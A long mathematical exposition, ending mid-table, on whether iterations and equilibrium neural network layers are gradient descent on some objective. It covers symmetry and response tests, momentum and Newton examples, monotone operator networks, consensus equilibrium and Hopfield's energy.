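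Brooks and Maas (2022) showed in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* that, under mild conditions, extending the metric smoothly to the rest point adds the requirement that the linearized flow at the minimum be symmetric in the inner product defined by the Hessian of E. One of their examples is a Markov chain that jumps at random among a finite number of sites. Its relative entropy, which measures how far the current probabilities are from their long-run values, falls over time if every site can be reached from every other. But the chain is a gradient flow of relative entropy only if it is reversible, meaning that in the long run jumps from any site A to any site B are as frequent as jumps from B to A. A chain that tends to cycle through its sites in one direction therefore lowers relative entropy without following its gradient in any metric.

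The theorem also has a version for discrete steps. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, showed that any sufficiently small update that lowers a smooth loss is a preconditioned gradient step on that loss. Their argument also covers updates that sometimes raise the loss, provided the loss is always lower after some fixed number of steps, because the loss averaged over that many steps then falls with each update.

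They also work out how distorted the metric must be. If the update makes an angle ψ with the direction of steepest descent, the least distorted metric that works has a largest eigenvalue (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times its smallest. For the rotating map and E = ½|z|², ψ is 38.7 degrees and the ratio is 4.3. An update at 89 degrees hardly lowers the loss, but it is also preconditioned descent, with a ratio of about 13,000. The ratio is therefore worth reporting whenever someone describes an update as descent in "some" metric.

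None of this means that a spiralling update fails to minimize. Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026), in *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*, designed a learning rule for a network that divides a fixed amount of flow among three outputs. Under this rule the prediction error on a chosen sample turns at one rate while it shrinks at another. The squared error falls at every moment, but the linearized dynamics have complex eigenvalues, so no smooth metric makes them a gradient flow near the point where learning ends. (With two outputs the error could not turn. The outputs have a fixed total, which leaves the error only one line to move along.)

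### Newton's method and momentum

Two textbook optimizers also fail the symmetry test. To minimize E, Newton's method repeats

z → z − H(z)⁻¹∇E(z).

Newton's method finds a root of ∇E in the same way that solvers find a root of the residual. Where the Hessian H is positive definite, it is preconditioned descent with H as the metric. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) similarly shows that, for flows whose metric is the Hessian of a convex function, the objective falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the state in that metric.

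Take E(z) = ½(z₁ + z₂)² + ¼(z₁ + z₂)⁴ + ½z₂², which is convex with its minimum at the origin. With u = z₁ + z₂ as before, the Newton update sends every state to

(2u³/(1 + 3u²), 0).

From (1, 0) it moves to (0.5, 0), then to about (0.143, 0) and (0.0055, 0), while E falls from 0.75 to 0.141, 0.010 and 0.000015. At (1, 0) the Jacobian is asymmetric, with rows (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 0), so this update is not a gradient step on any function. At the fixed point the Jacobian is zero and therefore symmetric, so a test only at that point would miss the asymmetry.

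When the Hessian is positive definite, a step of Newton's method is guaranteed to decrease the objective only if it is short enough. For example, E = √(1 + z²) is convex everywhere, but the full Newton step maps z to −z³, so the iteration goes from 2 to −8 and then to 512. If the Hessian is not positive definite, the method may move toward a saddle point or a maximum.

Momentum departs further from gradient descent. The method keeps a velocity v along with the position x, and at each step it computes

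v → βv − ηE′(x), and then x → x + v with the new v.

The state of the iteration is the pair (x, v). On E = ½x², with β = η = 0.5, one step multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which rotates it clockwise by 45 degrees and halves its squared length.

| Step | Position x | Velocity v | Objective ½x² | x² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
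| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian is asymmetric and its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.5i, so momentum is not gradient descent on the pair (x, v) in any smooth metric. The objective also doesn't fall at every step. At step 2 the position is exactly at the minimum, but the velocity carries it past and ½x² rises. The method still clearly minimizes ½x², because someone wrote the function down first and chose the update to minimize it, and x converges to the minimizer. Bárta treats a similar case in continuous time, a damped oscillator, which has many Lyapunov functions and many metrics everywhere except at its rest point.

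The rotating map is momentum descent in other coordinates. With β and η both equal to 0.41, momentum on ½x² has the eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.4i. The rotating map has the same eigenvalues, so a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other. The same is true of every linear map of the plane that spirals into its fixed point, with β = |λ|² and η = |1 − λ|², where λ is either eigenvalue of the map.

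A map with no energy may turn out to be an optimizer once we know which coordinate is the position. But if every planar spiral is momentum descent on some objective, a spiral is evidence of an objective only if there is an independent reason to treat a particular coordinate as the position.

### Objectives that come free with convergence

Every iteration that converges lowers some function, if the function can be chosen afterwards. A crude choice is the number of steps left until the state stays within 0.001 of its limit. This number falls by one at every step until it reaches zero, for a network, a cooling cup of coffee or anything else that settles.

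For a contraction, the squared distance |z − z*|² also falls at every step, but evaluating it requires already knowing z*, which is what the network is computing.

The squared residual |f(z) − z|² of a contraction also falls at every step, and one can compute it at any state without knowing z*. But it is just as empty an objective, because any equation has a squared residual. Work on neural networks that solve the equations of physics regularly uses this fact. *From Fermat's Principle to Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses minimization principles from physics where they exist and switches to the squared residual for systems with friction, which generally lack them. *Beyond Residuals* (2026) likewise limits energy-based methods to systems with a well-defined energy, a restriction that residual minimization doesn't have.

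More elaborate functions come from *converse Lyapunov theorems*, which show that stability implies the existence of a Lyapunov function. The version on the website Androma applies to a smooth flow dz/dt = F(z) with a rest point that nearby states stay near and converge to. On some neighbourhood of the rest point, there is then a differentiable function that is zero at the rest point, positive elsewhere, and strictly decreasing along the flow.

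Even the rate of decrease can be chosen. In *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022) consider functions that decrease at every state outside the *chain-recurrent set*, which roughly contains the states to which the system can return if one allows arbitrarily small errors. They show that on any compact set of states outside the chain-recurrent set, one can prescribe how fast the function decreases at each state. Such a function can hardly describe the system's objective, since its rate of decrease can be set at will.

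A smooth flow that converges stably to a rest point has a strict Lyapunov function nearby, by a converse theorem. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová showed that a flow with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient flow in some metric away from the rest point. Every such flow is therefore gradient descent on some function. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) describes this two-step argument explicitly. In this sense of minimizing, convergence does imply optimization, but saying that the flow optimizes something adds no information beyond the fact that it converges stably.

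Dropping the requirement that the metric be positive definite admits systems that never settle. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* defines a "linear-gradient" form that covers both systems with a Lyapunov function and systems that conserve some quantity.

Another construction adds variables instead of changing the metric. Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems*, work with two copies of the state, z and z′. With F(z) = f(z) − z for the residual, their energy is

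H(z, z′) = −(z − z′)ᵀF((z + z′)/2).

The first copy moves downhill on H while the second moves uphill. If they start at the same state, they stay together, and both follow the original flow dz/dt = F(z). The construction works for any differentiable F, symmetric or not. For f(z) = 0.5z + 1, it gives H = E(z) − E(z′), where E is the ordinary energy ¼(z − 2)². For the rotating map it gives

H = ¼|z|² − ¼|z′|² + 0.4(z₁z₂′ − z₂z₁′).

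The last term accounts for the rotation, and no function of a single copy could do this.

The equilibrium of this system is a saddle of H, a minimum in z and a maximum in z′. H is zero whenever z = z′, which holds throughout the network's ordinary computation, so H does not fall as the network runs and is the same near the fixed point as far from it. Scurria and colleagues use H for training instead. They add the cost to H, which drives the two copies apart, and the gap between them carries the error signal needed to train asymmetric networks. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* builds an energy for feedforward networks in the same way, by pairing the "forward" state with a "backward" one. Since even an ordinary feedforward network has an energy in this sense, we can infer little from such an energy about whether a network optimizes when it runs.

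### What gives an objective content

We should learn something from an objective that we could not have learned from convergence alone. At the least, we should be able to state it without knowing the fixed point. The countdown and the squared distance fail this test, as do functions from converse theorems when we can obtain them only by following the iteration to its end. The functions that Newton's method and momentum minimize pass because the user supplies them.

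The objective should also have one form across inputs. If each input could have its own unrelated function, we could always choose the distance to that input's fixed point. A better model is the objective behind a proximal map, φ(z) + ½|z − x|². The penalty φ is the same for every x, and the input enters only through a simple term chosen beforehand. What we learn about φ from one input therefore constrains the outputs for all the others.

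The squared residual is a harder case, because a single formula covers all inputs. But that formula contains all of f, so each new input changes the function in whatever way it changes f, and no part of the function has to stay fixed. The squared residual is also zero at every fixed point, good or bad. For example, the map z → 2z − 2 has the energy −½(z − 2)², which is highest at the fixed point z = 2, where the squared residual is lowest.

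Finally, an objective should rank states that the iteration never visits. Otherwise it only relabels the path that the state happens to take. A ranking of other states can be tested by starting the network in one of them and checking whether it goes where the objective implies. The doubled-variable energy fails this requirement because it is zero for every state that the original network could be in.

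These requirements can be met to different degrees, and a free choice of metric weakens all of them. Surace and colleagues make this point about neuroscience, where theories often hold that neurons or synapses follow the gradient of some cost function. A metric on n variables consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions of the state, or 500,500 when n is 1,000. If a theorist can fit these to the data as well, the hypothesis that the brain descends a given cost function predicts little about the path it takes. They recommend first choosing the metric on some principle, such as treating all neurons of the same type alike, and only then checking whether the dynamics follow a gradient. The same approach would suit claims about trained networks, because descent in a metric tailored to each state shows almost nothing, while descent in a constant metric with a small eigenvalue ratio is a substantial finding.

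### A test from responses to inputs

The requirement of one form across inputs leads to a measurement. Consider a layer whose output solves

z = σ(Wz + q),

where σ is a smooth, increasing function that acts on each coordinate separately and q is an input added inside it. Suppose that a single function φ explains all the outputs, in the sense that for every q the output z* is a stationary point of φ(z) − qᵀz. Then ∇φ(z*) = q. Differentiating with respect to q shows that the response dz*/dq is the inverse of the Hessian of φ, and the inverse of a symmetric matrix is symmetric. A small push on input i must therefore move output j exactly as far as the same push on input j moves output i.

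The layer's actual response follows from its own equation. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of σ at the fixed point. A small change dq in the input changes the output by dz = D(W dz + dq), and solving for dz gives

dz*/dq = (D⁻¹ − W)⁻¹.

Because D⁻¹ is diagonal, the response is symmetric exactly when W is. If W is symmetric, a suitable φ is the sum of the antiderivatives of σ⁻¹ over the coordinates, minus ½z · Wz. Its gradient is σ⁻¹(z) − Wz, which equals q at the fixed point.

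This test can pass where the symmetry test of the Jacobian fails. Let W have rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), and let the slopes of σ at the fixed point be 1 and 0.5. The Jacobian of the update is DW, with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.25), so the update is not a gradient step. But the response is symmetric, with rows (2.54, 0.68) and (0.68, 0.85), and the update is preconditioned descent on φ(z) − qᵀz. Since σ is increasing, zᵢ − σ((Wz + q)ᵢ) has the same sign as the objective's partial derivative, σ⁻¹(zᵢ) − (Wz + q)ᵢ, so each coordinate moves in the direction that lowers the objective. Here the metric is diagonal and determined by σ, so it doesn't have to be fitted afterwards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, use a similar fact to split trained recurrent networks into two parts. The symmetric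 part of the weights descends an energy in a metric that depends on the state, and any behavior beyond descent, such as cycling between memories, has to come from the asymmetric part.

In the first example of this section, by contrast, W = (0.5, 0.3; 0, 0.2), written row by row, and σ is the identity, so the response has rows (2, 0.75) and (0, 1.25). The second input affects the first output, but the first input doesn't affect the second output. No objective of the form φ(z) − qᵀz can produce this response, even though for each fixed q the update is preconditioned descent on a quadratic. That quadratic is E(z) − qᵀGz, up to a constant, so the input enters it through the metric G.

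The test therefore rules anything out only because we fixed the input term qᵀz in advance. If we could use qᵀMz with any matrix M we chose, every linear layer would pass, because the squared residual has this form with M = I − W. The term qᵀz is the natural choice when qᵢ acts as a push on coordinate i, as a force acts on a position. Scurria and colleagues encounter the same asymmetry when they nudge a physical network towards a target. The state responds through the inverse of the Jacobian of F, while the gradient needed for training involves the transpose of that inverse. An older learning algorithm that ignored this difference gives the correct gradient only for conservative forces.

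In practice, one can add a small q at coordinate i, solve for the new fixed point, and check whether coordinate j changes as much as i does when the same q is added at j. This needs no access to W, but the result depends on where q enters. If q is added outside σ, so that z = σ(Wz) + q, the response is (I − DW)⁻¹, which is symmetric only when the Jacobian DW is, so the experiment repeats the stricter test. If q can only take the form Ux, because a lower-dimensional input x reaches the state through a matrix U, the responses to x test only whether Uᵀ(D⁻¹ − W)⁻¹U is symmetric, and W may be asymmetric in ways they do not detect.

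Passing the test shows that the outputs are stationary points of a single objective, but they need not be minima. D⁻¹ − W has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum. If the slopes of σ never exceed 1 and every eigenvalue of a symmetric W is below 1, all the eigenvalues of D⁻¹ − W are positive, so for each q, φ is convex and the output is its only minimizer. But suppose W has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), σ is the hyperbolic tangent, and q = 0. The origin is then a fixed point with a symmetric response, but D⁻¹ − W has eigenvalues 3 and −1 there, so the origin is a saddle of the objective. A root-finding solver could still return it as the layer's output.

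## Fixed points that are equilibria and not minima

If a layer responds asymmetrically to its inputs, no objective of the form φ(z) − qᵀz accounts for its outputs. The outputs still satisfy z = f(z) exactly, which often describes a balance between parts of the state that pull in incompatible directions. Such balances can arise with as few as two units and are a subject of both game theory and monotone operator theory.

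### Two units with separate costs

Take a layer of two ReLU units, z = max(0, Wz + q), where W has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0) and q = (1, 1). The second unit inhibits the first, while the first excites the second. The fixed point solves z₁ = 1 − 0.5z₂ and z₂ = 1 + 0.5z₁, which gives (0.4, 1.2). Starting from (0, 0), the iteration passes through (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (0.25, 1.25), halving its distance to the fixed point at each step.

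Each unit's equation is the condition for a minimum of a cost of its own:

c₁ = ½z₁² − z₁ + 0.5z₁z₂,

c₂ = ½z₂² − z₂ − 0.5z₁z₂.

The cost c₁ is lowest at z₁ = 0.4 when z₂ is held at 1.2, and c₂ is lowest at z₂ = 1.2 when z₁ is held at 0.4. The fixed point is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no participant can lower its cost by changing only its own choice.

The two units have no shared objective of the form φ(z) − qᵀz. The gradient of φ would have to be (z₁ + 0.5z₂, z₂ − 0.5z₁), but its cross derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5, and they would have to be equal. The responses conflict in the same way, since raising q₁ by 1 raises z₂ by 0.4, but raising q₂ by 1 lowers z₁ by 0.4. Even for the single input (1, 1), the iteration is not gradient descent near the fixed point in any smooth metric, because the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are ±0.5i.

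The fixed point also does not minimize the total cost c₁ + c₂, which is lowest at (1, 1). Both units have lower costs at (0.5, 1.1) than at the fixed point, with c₁ at −0.10 instead of −0.08 and c₂ at −0.77 instead of −0.72. The iteration still leaves that state because each unit can lower its own cost further by changing only its own value.

However, this comparison depends on how we write the costs, since we can add any function of z₂ to c₁ without changing the first unit's best choice. For example, ½(z₁ − 1 + 0.5z₂)² differs from c₁ only by such a function, and it is zero at the fixed point. If we rewrite both costs this way, they add up to half the squared residual, which is the free objective that every fixed point has. So knowing how each unit responds to the other is not enough to determine whether the outcome is good for both.

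### Monotone maps and variational inequalities

A map F is *monotone* if, for every pair of states x and y,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0.

When x is a single number, this means F never decreases. F is *strongly monotone* with margin m > 0 if the left side is always at least m|x − y|².

The gradient of a convex function E is monotone. E lies above its tangents, so E(y) ≥ E(x) + ∇E(x) · (y − x), and the same holds with x and y exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives (∇E(x) − ∇E(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0, which is the definition of monotonicity. But a monotone map need not be a gradient, because monotonicity requires Rockafellar's cyclic condition only for lists of two states. A quarter-turn of the plane, for example, is monotone but is not the gradient of any function.

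A *variational inequality* uses such a map to define an equilibrium. Given a convex set C of feasible states, it asks for a z* in C such that

F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in C.

If F is the gradient of a convex function E, this condition means that no feasible direction leads downhill from z*, so z* minimizes E over C. For other maps, −F(z*) acts as a force on the state, and the condition means that this force has no positive component in any feasible direction.

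The fixed points of a ReLU layer solve a variational inequality. Let C be the set of states with no negative coordinates, and let F(z) = (I − W)z − q. Since Wz + q = z − F(z), a fixed point satisfies zᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − Fᵢ) in each coordinate. Either zᵢ is positive and Fᵢ is zero, or zᵢ is zero and Fᵢ is not negative. These conditions are the variational inequality for this C. If we change q to (1, 3) in the two-unit layer, the fixed point becomes (0, 3), where F = (0.5, 0). At that point Wz + q = (−0.5, 3), and the ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero.

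Other activation functions fit the same scheme. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, consider the layer z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is the proximal map of a convex function f. They prove that its fixed points are exactly the solutions of

0 ∈ (I − W)z − (Ux + b) + ∂f(z),

where ∂f(z) is the set of slopes of f at z. For ReLU, f is zero on the feasible states and infinite elsewhere.

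The condition on σ is mild. *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2018) shows that a function of a single number is the proximal map of a convex penalty that is lowest at zero exactly when it never decreases, never has a slope above 1, and sends zero to zero. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify. Applying such an activation solves a small minimization problem, so any obstacle to a shared objective has to come from the weights.

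### Networks with exactly one equilibrium

When W is symmetric, there is a shared objective. Kolter, in *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, a set of lecture slides, works through the case of a ReLU layer whose symmetric W has all its eigenvalues below 1. Consider the problem of minimizing

½ z · (I − W)z − q · z over all z without negative coordinates, with q = Ux + b.

This is a strictly convex quadratic program. A gradient step of size 1 from z gives Wz + q. Projecting the result onto the feasible states replaces negative coordinates with zero, which is what ReLU does. Each application of the layer is therefore one projected gradient step, and the fixed point is the program's only solution.

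Winston and Kolter's general design drops the symmetry and keeps the single fixed point. Their *monotone operator equilibrium network* builds its weights as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where training can choose any matrices A and B. The part B − Bᵀ is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses its sign. It contributes nothing to z · (I − W)z, because z · Bz and z · Bᵀz are the same number. What remains is m|z|² + |Az|², so F is strongly monotone with margin m for every choice of B. Conversely, Winston and Kolter show that every W with this margin has this form.

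Strong monotonicity rules out a second fixed point, and the proof does not require an energy. Suppose z and z′ both solve the variational inequality. Then F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0 and F(z′) · (z − z′) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≤ 0. Strong monotonicity makes the left side at least m|z − z′|², so z = z′.

When B = 0, W is symmetric and the quadratic program exists. It no longer exists once W has an antisymmetric part. The two-unit layer is an extreme case, with m = 1 and A = 0, so W = B − Bᵀ. These antisymmetric weights move its fixed point to (0.4, 1.2) from (1, 1), the minimizer of ½|z|² − q · z.

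Plain iteration can fail to converge to a fixed point even when that point is unique. Let W have rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), and let q = (10, 1). The margin is again 1, and the only fixed point is (1.6, 4.2). But iterating the ReLU layer from (0, 1) gives (8, 1), (8, 17), (0, 17) and then (0, 1) again, so the iteration cycles forever.

Damping solves the problem. For ReLU, the damped update is

z → max(0, (1 − α)z + α(Wz + q)).

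The damped update multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², where L is the largest factor by which I − W stretches any vector. This bound is below 1 whenever 0 < α < 2m/L², so the update is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it has a fixed point and converges to it. In the example, L² is 5, and α = 0.2 shrinks distances by at least a tenth at every step.

The difference matters in trained networks. Winston and Kolter trained a network with about a million parameters to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images. The damped iteration then failed to converge for α above 0.125, including α = 1, which is plain iteration. They instead used Peaceman–Rachford splitting, a method that inverts a matrix built from W and converges for every positive α.

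Kolter reports that monotone networks, which have this guarantee, are somewhat less accurate in practice than ordinary deep equilibrium models. Ordinary models usually satisfy the monotonicity condition at the start of training but soon violate it unless the design enforces it. We therefore can't assume that a trained equilibrium model is monotone, let alone symmetric.

Part of the loss may come from measuring monotonicity with the standard inner product. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) uses a weighted inner product instead, which allows more weight matrices and a more expressive set of networks.

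### Composing maps that each minimize something

Asymmetry can also arise when every layer is symmetric. Let P project the plane onto the horizontal axis and let Q project it onto the diagonal z₁ = z₂. Both are proximal maps with symmetric matrices: P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and all four entries of Q are 0.5. Applying Q and then P gives the matrix PQ, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which is not symmetric. The transpose of PQ is QP, so a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. The same holds for nonlinear layers with symmetric Jacobians, since the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians.

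Composing two linear proximal maps P and Q can still give an iteration that minimizes an objective. If P is invertible, PQ is symmetric under the metric P⁻¹, so the composition is preconditioned gradient descent.

Composing three proximal maps can produce an iteration that is not gradient descent in any smooth metric near its fixed point. For example, consider three lines through the origin at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each with a proximal map that keeps the component along the line and shrinks the perpendicular component to a fifth. The composition of the three maps has eigenvalues of about 0.072 ± 0.053i, so it spirals into the origin. Gradient descent in a smooth metric would have real eigenvalues there.

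Combettes and Pesquet study this situation in general. They take a block of m layers, each consisting of a linear map, a bias and a proximal activation, and they apply the block repeatedly. Write xᵢ for the output of layer i, with x₀ = xₘ because the block feeds back into itself. The outputs at a fixed point solve the system

bᵢ ∈ xᵢ − Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + ∂φᵢ(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, m,

where φᵢ is the penalty behind the activation of layer i. They also give conditions on the weights under which the iteration converges to such a solution. In general, they say, the system does not come from a minimization problem.

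They mention an exception, which they call "rather restrictive", in which the fixed point does minimize an objective. The outputs of all the layers form one long state, and the weights form one large matrix M that maps this state to the next layer inputs. If M is symmetric and I − M is monotone, where I is the identity matrix, the fixed point minimizes a quadratic plus the penalties. For one layer, this only requires a symmetric W₁ with no eigenvalue above 1. For two layers, it requires W₂ = W₁ᵀ, so that each layer influences the other through the same weights. With three or more layers in the ring, layer 1 feeds layer 2 but layer 2 does not feed layer 1 directly, so M is symmetric only if all the weights are zero.

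### Projecting onto three sets in turn

Going from two maps to three also settles a problem from the 1960s. Suppose that C₁ and C₂ are convex sets with no common point, and that a path starts anywhere, moves to the nearest point of C₂, then to the nearest point of C₁, and so on. If one of the sets is bounded, the path converges to a cycle between two points, y₁ in C₁ and y₂ in C₂, each the nearest point of its set to the other. This pair minimizes |y₁ − y₂| over the two sets, so the limit solves an optimization problem.

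With three sets, the path settles into a triangle of points satisfying

y₁ = P₁y₂, y₂ = P₂y₃, y₃ = P₃y₁,

where Pᵢ sends a point to the nearest point of Cᵢ. The obvious guess is that the triangle has the shortest possible perimeter, but this was already known to be wrong. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no other function works either. In two or more dimensions, for three or more sets, there is no function Φ whose minimizers over the sets are exactly the limit cycles for every choice of closed convex sets.

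Suppose that the cycles always minimize some function Φ(y₁, y₂, y₃). Let C₁ contain only the origin, let C₂ contain only a point z, and let C₃ be any convex set. In the cycle, y₃ is then the point of C₃ nearest to the origin, wherever z is. So for every C₃, that point must minimize Φ(0, z, ·) over C₃, and Baillon and colleagues show that this makes Φ(0, z, ·) constant on almost every sphere around the origin.

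Now let z have length 1, and choose a radius ρ > 1 at which both Φ(0, z, ·) and Φ(0, −z, ·) are constant on the sphere. Let C₂ be the segment from −z to z. If C₃ contains only ρz, the cycle has y₂ = z, so Φ(0, z, ρz) < Φ(0, −z, ρz). If C₃ contains only −ρz, the cycle has y₂ = −z, so Φ(0, −z, −ρz) < Φ(0, z, −ρz). Since each function is constant on the sphere,

Φ(0, z, ρz) < Φ(0, −z, ρz) = Φ(0, −z, −ρz) < Φ(0, z, −ρz) = Φ(0, z, ρz),

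which is impossible.

The contradiction arises because y₃ affects y₂ directly, but y₂ affects y₃ only through y₁. If each point instead moves to the projection of the average of all the others, every point directly affects every other. Baillon and colleagues show that the points then converge to a minimizer of the sum of squared distances between all pairs, provided one of the sets is bounded.

The theorem rules out a single function Φ that works for all choices of sets, but a suitable Φ may exist for a particular choice. For instance, if the three sets have a common point, the cycles are their common points, which minimize the sum of squared distances. The theorem does imply that no general formula turns three-layer networks of projections into minimization problems. Combettes and Pesquet cite it as showing that the solutions of such a network "do not minimize any function". That is too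 strong if we fix the sets, because we can always write down a function that is lowest at a known solution.

### Consensus equilibrium

Engineers who combine several learned maps have made equilibrium an explicit design principle. Buzzard, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Plug-and-Play Unplugged*, start with maps F₁, …, F_N, each of which improves an image in some way. One may pull it towards the measurements, and another may remove noise. A *consensus equilibrium* is an image x together with one push uᵢ for each map, such that

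Fᵢ(x + uᵢ) = x for every i, and Σ μᵢuᵢ = 0,

where the weights μᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each map exactly undoes its own push, and the pushes balance.

If every Fᵢ is the proximal map of a convex function fᵢ, the equilibria are exactly the minimizers of Σ μᵢfᵢ. In that case, Fᵢ(x + uᵢ) = x makes uᵢ a subgradient of fᵢ at x (up to a constant factor), so x minimizes the sum exactly when some choice of these uᵢ satisfies Σ μᵢuᵢ = 0. If some of the maps are not proximal, the equilibrium equations still make sense, but there may be no such sum to minimize.

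Buzzard and colleagues tested the idea with five neural networks, each trained to remove a different amount of noise. They applied the networks to images whose noise matched none of the five, and combined them with a map that pulled towards the noisy image. They write that the networks are "almost certainly" not proximal maps of any function. Even without an objective to minimize, the equilibrium was better than the best single network in 23 of 24 tests, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better). On one photograph of peppers, the best single network scored 31.33 decibels, the equilibrium 31.79, and a network trained for the correct noise level 31.80.

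Reehorst and Schniter found that the algorithms of Romano, Elad and Milanfar, whose supposed objective they had refuted, also compute consensus equilibria. The simplest case is removing noise from an image y with a denoiser f, when the two have equal weight. The algorithms then return an x such that

y − x = x − f(x).

The fixed point x lies exactly halfway between the noisy image y and f(x), the denoised version of x. The derivative of x with respect to y is therefore the inverse of 2I − J, where J is the Jacobian of f at x. If J is asymmetric, this derivative is too, and no objective of the form φ(x) − yᵀx has these fixed points as its minima.

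### What "minimizes nothing" means

Every fixed point minimizes the squared residual, so it is never literally true that a fixed point minimizes nothing. Riccio, Ehrhardt and Benning (2022) also note this in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*. *Performance Analysis of Plug-and-Play ADMM* (2018) gives three optimization problems with the same consensus equilibrium and describes one of them as "just a restatement of the equilibrium".

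The claim that a layer minimizes nothing is useful only if it specifies which functions it excludes. For a layer z = σ(Wz + q), the natural choice is functions of the form φ(z) − qᵀz, with the same φ for every q. The two-unit layer minimizes no function of this form, because its response to q is asymmetric and so no single φ makes every output a stationary point.

A different version of the claim is that, as the iteration approaches a particular fixed point, its update is not gradient descent on any function in any smooth metric. Complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian at that point prove this. If σ is smooth and strictly increasing, they also prove the first version, because a symmetric W gives the Jacobian real eigenvalues. The first version does not imply this one. For example, the layer whose W has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.2) has an asymmetric response, but for each input it descends a quadratic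 in a constant metric.

When a network has several fixed points for the same input, an energy would let us rank them and call one a better solution than another. Without an energy, we have only the equilibrium conditions, which hold equally at all of them. Buzzard and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the smallest pushes, but this is an extra rule that does not follow from the maps.

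## Which network architectures have an energy

The layer z → tanh(Wz + b) fails the symmetry test even when the weight matrix W is symmetric, because the slopes of tanh scale the rows of W by different amounts. A continuous-time version of this layer does have an energy, and it is one of the best known in neural network research.

### Hopfield's energy

Give each unit an internal value uᵢ and an output zᵢ = tanh(uᵢ), and let the internal value drift towards the total input that the unit receives:

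duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ.

At rest u = Wz + b, so the network has the same fixed points as the layer. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, proposed equations of this kind as a model of nerve cells, in which zᵢ stands for a firing rate and the lag comes from the electrical capacitance of the cell membrane. With the electrical constants set to 1, his energy is

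E(z) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ + S(z),

where S(z) adds up, over all units, the integral of artanh (the inverse of tanh) from 0 to zᵢ.

To check that E falls, differentiate it with respect to one output. Each zᵢ appears in the double sum both as a first factor and as a second factor, so

∂E/∂zᵢ = −½ Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ)zⱼ − bᵢ + uᵢ.

This is the one place where symmetry matters. If Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ, the right-hand side is exactly −duᵢ/dt, and the chain rule gives

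dE/dt = −Σᵢ (duᵢ/dt)(dzᵢ/dt) = −Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ²)(duᵢ/dt)².

The factor 1 − zᵢ² is the slope of tanh, which is positive, so every unit whose state is still changing lowers E. If the weights are asymmetric, the update to unit i uses Wᵢⱼ, but E depends only on the average of Wᵢⱼ and Wⱼᵢ, and this difference can make E increase.

Hopfield drew the energy contours of a two-unit network and remarked that the state does not in general cross them at right angles. Van der Schaft (2026) shows in *Hopfield neural networks as port-Hamiltonian and gradient systems* that the flow is a gradient flow of E under a different metric, which weights unit i by 1/(1 − zᵢ²), the slope of artanh. The state does cross the contours at right angles in that metric. (In the electrical circuit E has the units of power, so strictly it isn't an energy.) Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had already published a Lyapunov function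 for a broader family of networks in 1983, and they too required symmetric connections.

Hopfield expected approximate symmetry to be enough in practice, as experiments with his earlier model of two-state units had suggested. But some of his colleagues had used systematic asymmetry to make a circuit of six artificial neurons step through a sequence of states. More recently, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained a network of 64 units to reproduce the van der Pol oscillator, whose sustained oscillation no network with symmetric weights could reproduce.

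### Updating one unit at a time, or all at once

The proof above covers only continuous motion, but a computer runs the layer in discrete steps. Suppose first that the units update one at a time and that no unit feeds back on itself (Wᵢᵢ = 0). With the other outputs fixed, E is a convex function of zᵢ with its minimum where artanh(zᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ. The update sets zᵢ to this minimum, so E can't increase.

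When all the units update at once, each one moves to the value that is best for the others' old outputs, which change in the same step. Let W have rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), so that each unit inhibits the other, and let b = 0.

| Update | All at once: state | E | One at a time: state | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.76 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.76 |
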